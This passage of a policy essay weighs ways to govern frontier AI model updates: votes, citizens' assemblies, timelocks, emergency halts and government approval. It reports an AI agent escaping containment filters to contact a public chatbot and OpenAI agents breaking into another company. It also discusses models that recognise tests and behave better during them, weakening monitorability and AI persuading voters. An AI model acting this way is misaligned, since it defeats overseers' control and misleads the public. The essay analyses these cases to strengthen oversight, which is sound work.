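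Optimism's *Introducing improvements to the Protocol Upgrade process* explains that, in normal times, the Security Council is supposed only to carry out others' decisions. The Foundation, by contrast, can roll back a release without a vote. It can also refuse or limit an approved proposal that it considers unsafe or contrary to Optimism's purposes, as long as it explains why. An AI developer would almost certainly want the same right. Voters could then stop some things the developer wanted, but they couldn't force it to do anything it called unsafe.

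Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a small group with power over a much larger organisation, though it elects directors and doesn't approve individual updates.

### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly at random, who hear evidence and discuss a question before recommending an answer. Organisers usually invite a large random sample, then draw members from the volunteers to match the population by age, region and other characteristics.

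Random selection makes seats very expensive to buy in advance, because nobody knows who will get them. If a model has 300 million users, paying half of them $10 each to support an update would cost $1.5 billion. After the draw, an attacker would need to bribe only 76 members of a 150-person assembly, which would cost $7.6 million even at $100,000 each. Organisers can make bribery harder by keeping names private until the end, holding a secret ballot and using each assembly only once.

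Larger panels also help. If 40% of the public supports a company's position, those supporters would win a majority in about one in 200 randomly drawn panels of 150 people, but in about one in five panels of 15. These estimates assume that everyone invited takes part, and most people don't. When Climate Assembly UK invited 30,000 households in November 2019, only about 1,700 people volunteered for 110 places.

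An organised minority could exploit random selection by persuading its supporters to accept their invitations. Suppose a campaign's supporters are 10% of the public, and 60% of those invited accept, compared with 5% of everyone else invited. The supporters would make up 57% of the volunteers. Balancing the group by age and region wouldn't correct this, but balancing it by opinion could. Climate Assembly UK, for example, matched its members' level of concern about climate change to the public's.

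Random selection also requires oversight of the people who run the draw. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. Optimism once planned to draw lots for seats on a council that measured the results of its grants, but Goverland's copy of the plan shows that candidates had to meet at least two of three conditions, such as analytical skills or a good reputation in the community. The Foundation would also have run the draw. The plan won 50.7% of the vote (26.04 million to 25.35 million), below the 51% that Optimism's manual requires for similar decisions, and Optimism held an election instead.

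### Does deliberation improve decisions?

The evidence is encouraging but depends on how organisers run the discussion. In 2019 Stanford researchers brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend with balanced briefing papers, moderated groups and experts. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart. The researchers who measured this effect also helped design the event, so independent replications would be useful.

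An earlier experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. Researchers put people from liberal Boulder in some groups and people from conservative Colorado Springs in others. Both sides became more extreme after discussing climate change and other disputed issues. An assembly of only a model's keenest users might also become more extreme.

Ireland offers some evidence that a randomly selected group can handle a bitter dispute. In 2017, 64% of voting members of its citizens' assembly supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. This suggests that the assembly's views were close to the public's, though it doesn't show that its decision was right.

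Abortion is mainly a question of values, and both sides could choose their own experts. With a frontier model, the developer often has the only copy of the test results and employs many of the people who understand them. Without bribing anyone, it could influence an assembly by deciding which question members discuss, leaving inconvenient tests out of the briefing, or choosing witnesses who all share its assumptions. Meta's community forums had this weakness because Meta set the agenda.

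Organisers could let the developer's critics write part of the briefing and choose half the witnesses, and let members call other witnesses. Members could also have the right to reject the question they are given. If confidential test results matter, an independent tester could see them and answer members' questions. None of this guarantees balance, because someone still has to choose the critics and the tester.

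### Three months to revise a behaviour specification

Suppose a developer wants to change how its model talks to users about medical treatment, and has three months to decide. It could combine several of these designs:

1. In the first three weeks, the developer publishes the draft and an independent body draws 150 people, including patients who don't use the model.
2. Over the next six weeks, they hear from doctors, patients' groups, the developer and its critics, then suggest changes.
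3. In week ten, technical experts check whether the developer can train the model to follow the revised text.
4. In week eleven, users, employees and businesses can veto it.
5. A two-week timelock follows, which leaves time for a final review by a guardian who can send the text back but can't rewrite it.

Someone who captured the user vote could at most delay the change, and someone who bribed the experts would still have to get past the assembly and the veto. But keeping the stages independent matters more than adding stages, because a single company that organised the draw, wrote the briefing and appointed the guardian could control the result at every stage.

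A process like this leaves enough time for disagreement. Under Optimism's old rules, an upgrade that voters vetoed three times would have taken about nine weeks, including a three-week pause at the end, if the expert board didn't need to vote again. But a developer that updates its models every two or three weeks couldn't do this for every update, so it would have to reserve the process for important changes.

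### Hours to withdraw a dangerous update

An emergency allows no time for an assembly or even a one-week veto. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and people began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a control for stopping the model failed, which may partly explain the delay.

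OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that work would resume only after the company confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system again. A slower body could have helped decide whether those conditions were strict enough, but it couldn't have made the decision to pause in time.

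By November, OpenAI had its 35-second halt system, which also stops a model's output if the system itself fails. Optimism's upgrades have the opposite default, since they go ahead unless enough people object. Constant monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at about 20% of that used by the model activity being monitored.

These halts covered research systems, so the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a better guide to how long it takes to pull a model that millions of people are using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI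 wanted to avoid causing new faults. A one-week veto period that opened on Sunday would have closed five or six days after users had the old model back.

Somebody therefore needs authority to act first. A developer could limit the danger by letting an emergency team restore an earlier version or restrict access, but not release anything new. The team's decision could expire after two weeks unless an independent body renewed it. Even this power would be worth capturing, because a competitor might pay to have a successful model taken offline. Restoring an earlier version may also bring back faults that the update had fixed.

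The team wouldn't have to belong to the developer. In August 2026 American lawmakers were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). An outside body might act when the company had a financial reason to wait, but it would need to receive the same alerts as the company's staff almost as quickly.

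### The designs against the five tests

The table applies the five tests from the first section. Plain text marks observations from the cases above, and italics mark inferences about how a design would work for AI.

| Design | Who holds power? | Who uses it? | What does capture cost? | Can they judge the question? | Are affected people included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two houses with a veto | Four groups at Optimism, until the Foundation paused three | At most 3.57% opposed any of six upgrades | *Winning over about 20 organisations could be enough to block an update* | Experts approved upgrades first, until token holders abolished their board | Users and businesses had votes; *bystanders would not* |
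| Timelock | The same people as in the original vote | Compound's members reacted in time; Term's did not | *Little more than before if nobody is watching* | *More time to study an update* | *Only if they can object during the delay* |
| Guardian or security council | A few people | They acted at Curve and Optimism | Three stolen keys at Radiant | *Often, if they are technical experts* | *Only if the members choose to consider them* |
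| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of volunteers | *Most members, once they have agreed to serve* | *Very high before the draw, much lower afterwards* | Balanced discussion reduced divisions; *confidential AI tests would be harder* | *Yes, if the draw covers everyone affected* |
| Emergency halt by the developer | Company staff | OpenAI stopped a run after two and a half hours | *Influence over a few managers* | Staff see the alerts directly | No |

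## Could a stakeholder vote legitimately approve a model change?

If a developer combined the best of these defences and no narrow interest could capture its vote, the result would reliably show what the voters wanted. People outside the electorate could still object that nobody had asked them, and the voters might have approved a dangerous model. A vote is legitimate only if people have good reason to accept the result, including those who lost and those who couldn't take part.

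### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists often distinguish three reasons to accept a decision: the right people took part (input legitimacy), the process was fair (throughput legitimacy), and the results are good (output legitimacy). A decision can do well on one and badly on another. Users' ratings helped to shape the flattering update to GPT-4o, so participation was wide, but the result was poor. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a good result, but outsiders had no say in it. Facebook let every user vote in 2012, but the process was hardly fair, because a turnout rule let the company ignore the result.

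Not every update needs the same kind of approval. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) looks at automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. It argues that private power over these decisions needs justification, as state power does, but that the right way to justify it depends on the kind of power and how burdensome the process is. On that view, a developer could change a model's tone after announcing it, but would need much stronger grounds to loosen a safeguard against cyberattacks.

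Access to a model is also different from a say over it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: spreading AI's use, development, profits or governance. A developer could give its model away, or sell tokens to millions of investors, and still let a few executives decide every update. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues) criticises technology companies for talking about democracy without working out how people could govern AI together.

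### Should everyone affected have a vote?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a town votes to dump its waste in a river, the towns downstream have no reason to accept the result, even if the vote was unanimous.

A hospital might use a frontier model to help decide which patients to see first, and an update might change how the model ranks chest pain. If the hospital has 500 staff with accounts and treats 100,000 patients a year, a vote of the model's users would include all 500 staff but only the patients who use the model themselves. Other rules about who can vote would leave out different people.

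| Electorate | Who could vote on the update | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Owners, in proportion to their shares | Staff and patients who own no shares |
| Token holders | Anyone who can afford tokens | Staff and patients who have none |
| Users | The hospital's staff | Patients who don't use the model |
| The developer's employees | The people who build the model | Almost everyone it affects |
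| A random sample of one country's public | A cross-section that includes patients | People in other countries |

A random sample does best, but even a worldwide one wouldn't solve every problem with the principle. Nobody knows in advance whom an update will harm. Hugging Face's staff had no particular reason to think of themselves as stakeholders in an unreleased OpenAI research model before OpenAI's agents broke into their company. If everyone who might be affected should vote, the electorate for a frontier model is close to the whole world. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, accept that the affected group grows with a system's reach, but favour involving representative groups rather than everybody.

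People also have different stakes in an update. Suppose one saves a million users a few seconds a day but gives 10,000 patients a higher risk of a missed diagnosis. With equal votes, the patients would make up about 1% of the electorate. Giving them more votes would be fairer, but whoever measured each person's stake would have a good deal of control over the result.

A narrower principle would give votes only to people who must follow the rules. This works for a club, and it would suit rules about what users may ask a model to do. But it would exclude bystanders, who have no contract with the developer and can't protect themselves by switching to another model.

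### What a vote could add

Supporters of voting often appeal to consent. Users already accept a developer's terms, but this is weak consent if they have little choice. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts use it. A vote would at least let them refuse an update together, but it wouldn't mean that each of them had agreed to an update that passed. If one passes by 55% to 45%, the minority has consented only to deciding by vote.

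A ballot could also make a developer more accountable by requiring it to explain an update publicly before release. However, voters who reject an update can't dismiss the executives who proposed it, and nobody can remove voters for approving a bad update.

The best argument for a vote is that it limits the power of a few executives, even if voters aren't especially wise. Seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most of Anthropic's business, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule their own safety advisers. If either company wanted to remove a popular safeguard for commercial reasons, a binding veto could block the change, and the threat of a veto might discourage the company from trying.

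The veto would have to be real. Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation". On its lowest rungs, officials merely educate or manipulate people. In the middle, officials consult people but can ignore them, which Arnstein called tokenism. At the top, people share or control the decision. The company consultations described earlier mostly belong in the middle. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that real control would include the power to refuse a system, which participants seldom have.

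### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to giving more people a direct say in more decisions about AI.

Himmelreich's first objection is that calls for democratic control of AI rest on weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain the argument, participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions. Coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives would justify it, but Himmelreich thinks AI creates neither by itself. On this view, a court can imprison someone with or without software, so democratic control should apply to the court rather than the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that technology and society are too closely connected to separate in this way, and that being unable to avoid AI is a form of coercion.

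Their reply uses "coercion" too broadly. People can't easily avoid electricity either, yet the public doesn't vote on each adjustment to the grid. But Himmelreich wrote before ChatGPT existed. One update to a general-purpose model can now change what happens in hospitals, schools and courts at the same time, and no single institution among them controls it. This seems a good reason to give the public some representation, though not necessarily a vote.

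Himmelreich also objects that more participation would duplicate existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators. This objection is convincing where a regulator has real authority, but less so in California, where developers still set their own safety thresholds.

The third objection is the time that voting takes, which Himmelreich thinks leads to injustice. If 300 million users each spent 20 minutes studying an update, one ballot would take 100 million hours, or about 50,000 years of full-time work. People with spare time would also have more influence than people with two jobs. An assembly of 150 people who each spent 40 hours on the question would need only 6,000 hours, and the organisers could pay them.

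Fourth, Himmelreich warns that popular decisions have moral blind spots. Most users might vote to stop safety testing in languages they don't speak. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley similarly worries about people who treat democracy as a search for the majority's true values and then push minorities to conform. The last objection is that participation is the wrong remedy for injustice. If a model gives worse advice to patients with a rare disease, they need someone to correct the model, and a vote in which healthy people outnumber them may not help.

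Himmelreich concludes that governments should instead make their administrative and executive decisions more democratic. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but argues that eight common objections to it rest on misconceptions. *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) doubts that regulation alone can deal with the power of the companies that provide such systems. On balance, Himmelreich has a strong case against frequent mass ballots and a weaker one against letting a representative group set limits on what a developer may do.

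### A veto for each group

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose matching the amount of participation to the risk. Low-risk uses of language models would need only public comments and hearings, and medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, stakeholder groups would share the decision with the developer and could veto it. They recognise seven kinds of expertise, held by technical practitioners, academics, elected representatives, civil society groups, industry, affected communities and international partners.

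This would include far more of the affected people than a vote of users or shareholders. But if each of the seven groups had a veto and independently opposed one update in ten, only 48% of updates would pass. The blocked updates could include repairs and new safeguards.

The plan would take more than six years. Cities would test it for the first two years, and binding rules for uses such as automated political advertising would follow over the next two. A developer that updates its model every seventeen days would make about 43 updates before the first binding rules began. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no clear method for choosing legitimate community representatives and that their way of weighting stakeholders may overlook strategic manipulation. Without a clear method for choosing representatives, whoever picks the one for "affected communities" would hold much of that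 group's power.

### Can voters judge the evidence?

Voters need to know what an update does, but some of the evidence has to stay secret. A full report on how a model helped testers design a weapon could teach readers to do the same. Developers may also have commercial reasons to hide bad results.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules on frontier AI would require companies to publish reports on their safety tests with "appropriate redactions". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the developer would both write the report and decide what to leave out. The blueprint's annual audit wouldn't solve this, because auditors would check whether the company had followed its own policy, not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that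 someone independent settle disputes over redactions. Voters still couldn't read the redacted parts, but they would know that someone outside the company had read them.

Even complete test results can mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with real users. Monitoring after release may not catch the difference either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than the UK's AI Security Institute expected.

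Suppose one update in ten is dangerous, and tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones and never fail a safe one. An update that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well in them, the tests catch only 45%, and the chance that a passing update is dangerous rises to 5.8%. Voters would see a pass in both cases. A larger electorate wouldn't help, because everyone would rely on the same result. Executives and regulators can be fooled in the same way, but they can order new tests, while voters can usually only approve or reject the update.

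### When a model campaigns for itself

Many voters would ask an AI model to explain the ballot, and that model might be the one they were voting on. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

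AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

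*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a more reassuring field experiment, in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, support had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more detailed measure of opinion showed a small effect. By comparison, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

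The two results are compatible because AI persuades well once a conversation about the subject begins, but such conversations are rare. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views didn't shift any further.

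A ballot on a model could make such conversations common, since the developer could put an "ask about this vote" button on every user's screen. The expected change in support is

change = share of voters who have the conversation × effect of one conversation

If a fifth of voters had a conversation that moved their support by 21 points toward the developer's side, the overall result would move by 4.2 points. In an otherwise evenly divided vote of 1 million people, that side would win by 84,000 votes. Covert persuasion that moved everyone by 1 point would produce a margin of 20,000 votes. Open conversations could produce the same margin by reaching about one voter in twenty.

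These figures are rough. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans don't have firm views on it, and in a real campaign opponents would argue back. But most people probably have even weaker views on model updates. The effect of a conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this would help little if the ballot closed the same week as the conversation.

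Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies could sway contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting its own models to a factual summary that both sides had approved. Outside testers could check whether the models kept to the summary, because any persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful, since people who used the covertly persuasive chatbot thought it more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

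### Is the approved model the one in use?

A vote means little if the developer can run a different model from the one voters approved. One defence is to publish a hash of the model's weights with the ballot. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the weights would change it. After the vote, an inspector could recalculate the hash from the copies running in the developer's data centres. The inspector would need access to every copy, because the developer could show the approved model in one data centre while serving most users a different model from another.

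A complete record of the approved model would have to include its instructions, filters and other settings as well as its weights, because these can also change how the model behaves. Velez and colleagues made their chatbot covertly persuasive by changing its instructions, without retraining it. A developer may need to change some settings within hours to stop an attack, and could log these urgent changes for later review.

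Testers can also talk to the deployed model and look for unexpected behaviour. If a hidden change affects a fraction f of conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random conversations is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At the 3.4% rate in the field experiment, testers would need 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the covert argument at least once. If the change affected only one conversation in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 conversations. They would also have to recognise the behaviour and use accounts that looked like ordinary users' accounts, since the developer could otherwise direct testers to the approved version.

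### Questions of value and findings of danger

The case for voting is strongest on questions that experts can't settle. For example, whether a model should write erotica for adults or give its own opinion on moral disputes depends largely on what people value, so the public's view is directly relevant. Basic rights should still limit what a majority can impose on everyone else.

Whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon is a question of fact, so the model won't become any safer if 90% of users vote that it can't. Users who approve the release anyway also accept a risk on behalf of people who had no vote.

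Most important updates involve both kinds of question. Suppose testers estimate that a change to medical advice would help 10,000 people who can't see a doctor and seriously mislead 20. Experts can improve the two estimates, but they have no special authority to decide whether helping the 10,000 justifies misleading the 20. An assembly that included patients could reasonably make that judgement, as long as the estimates were reported to it honestly.

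Voting on a limit before anyone knows the results would be safer. The public might decide, for instance, that a model may make no more than one serious error in 100,000 medical conversations. Independent testers would then measure each update, and voters could not approve one that failed. One limit could cover many updates, so people wouldn't have to vote every two or three weeks. A developer that had spent heavily on a model that failed would also find it harder to argue for an exception.

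This works only for dangers that testers can measure. Khan notes that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A limit on something nobody can measure would leave the real decision to whoever interpreted the tests.

### Approval by government

A government could apply such limits. It already answers to voters, including those who have never used a particular model, and its staff can examine secret evidence. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

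Khan argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice, and that it would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. Bittensor's plan for software changes has the same weakness, because it treats silence as approval. The blueprint would still hold companies liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. Khan suggests a short extension when CAISI runs out of time.

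Anthropic published a different plan eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. This plan is better suited to catastrophic risks. But it would also let one agency stop a model for political reasons, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

Either plan would need a lot of staff. Khan reports that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and counts roughly five frontier developers. If each made an update every seventeen days, CAISI would face about 107 a year and would have less than $1 million for each, even if it did nothing else. OpenAI's blueprint would exempt later versions of a model below certain thresholds. This is sensible, but whoever set the thresholds would decide which updates were exempt.

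Companies can capture regulators too, without buying votes. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it tests and use measurements they supply. It would also have to hire people from those companies, and some might hope to return. Private auditors would depend on developers for their fees. Khan recommends published methods, independent checks on them and rules on conflicts of interest. Khan also suggests that government staff could do the assessments themselves while there are so few developers.

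Congress was considering several frontier AI bills in December 2026. Who writes a bill's tests and whether officials can stop a release will matter more than whether the tests are labeled mandatory. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI was ready, neither level of government could enforce much.

An American agency would still answer only to Americans, although its decisions would affect people everywhere. Within the United States, it could do much of what Himmelreich recommends. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Congress could also create a citizens' assembly to set limits on acceptable risk, and give anyone harmed by a model the right to appeal. A hospital patient harmed by a model could then challenge its approval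 without having shares, tokens or an account.
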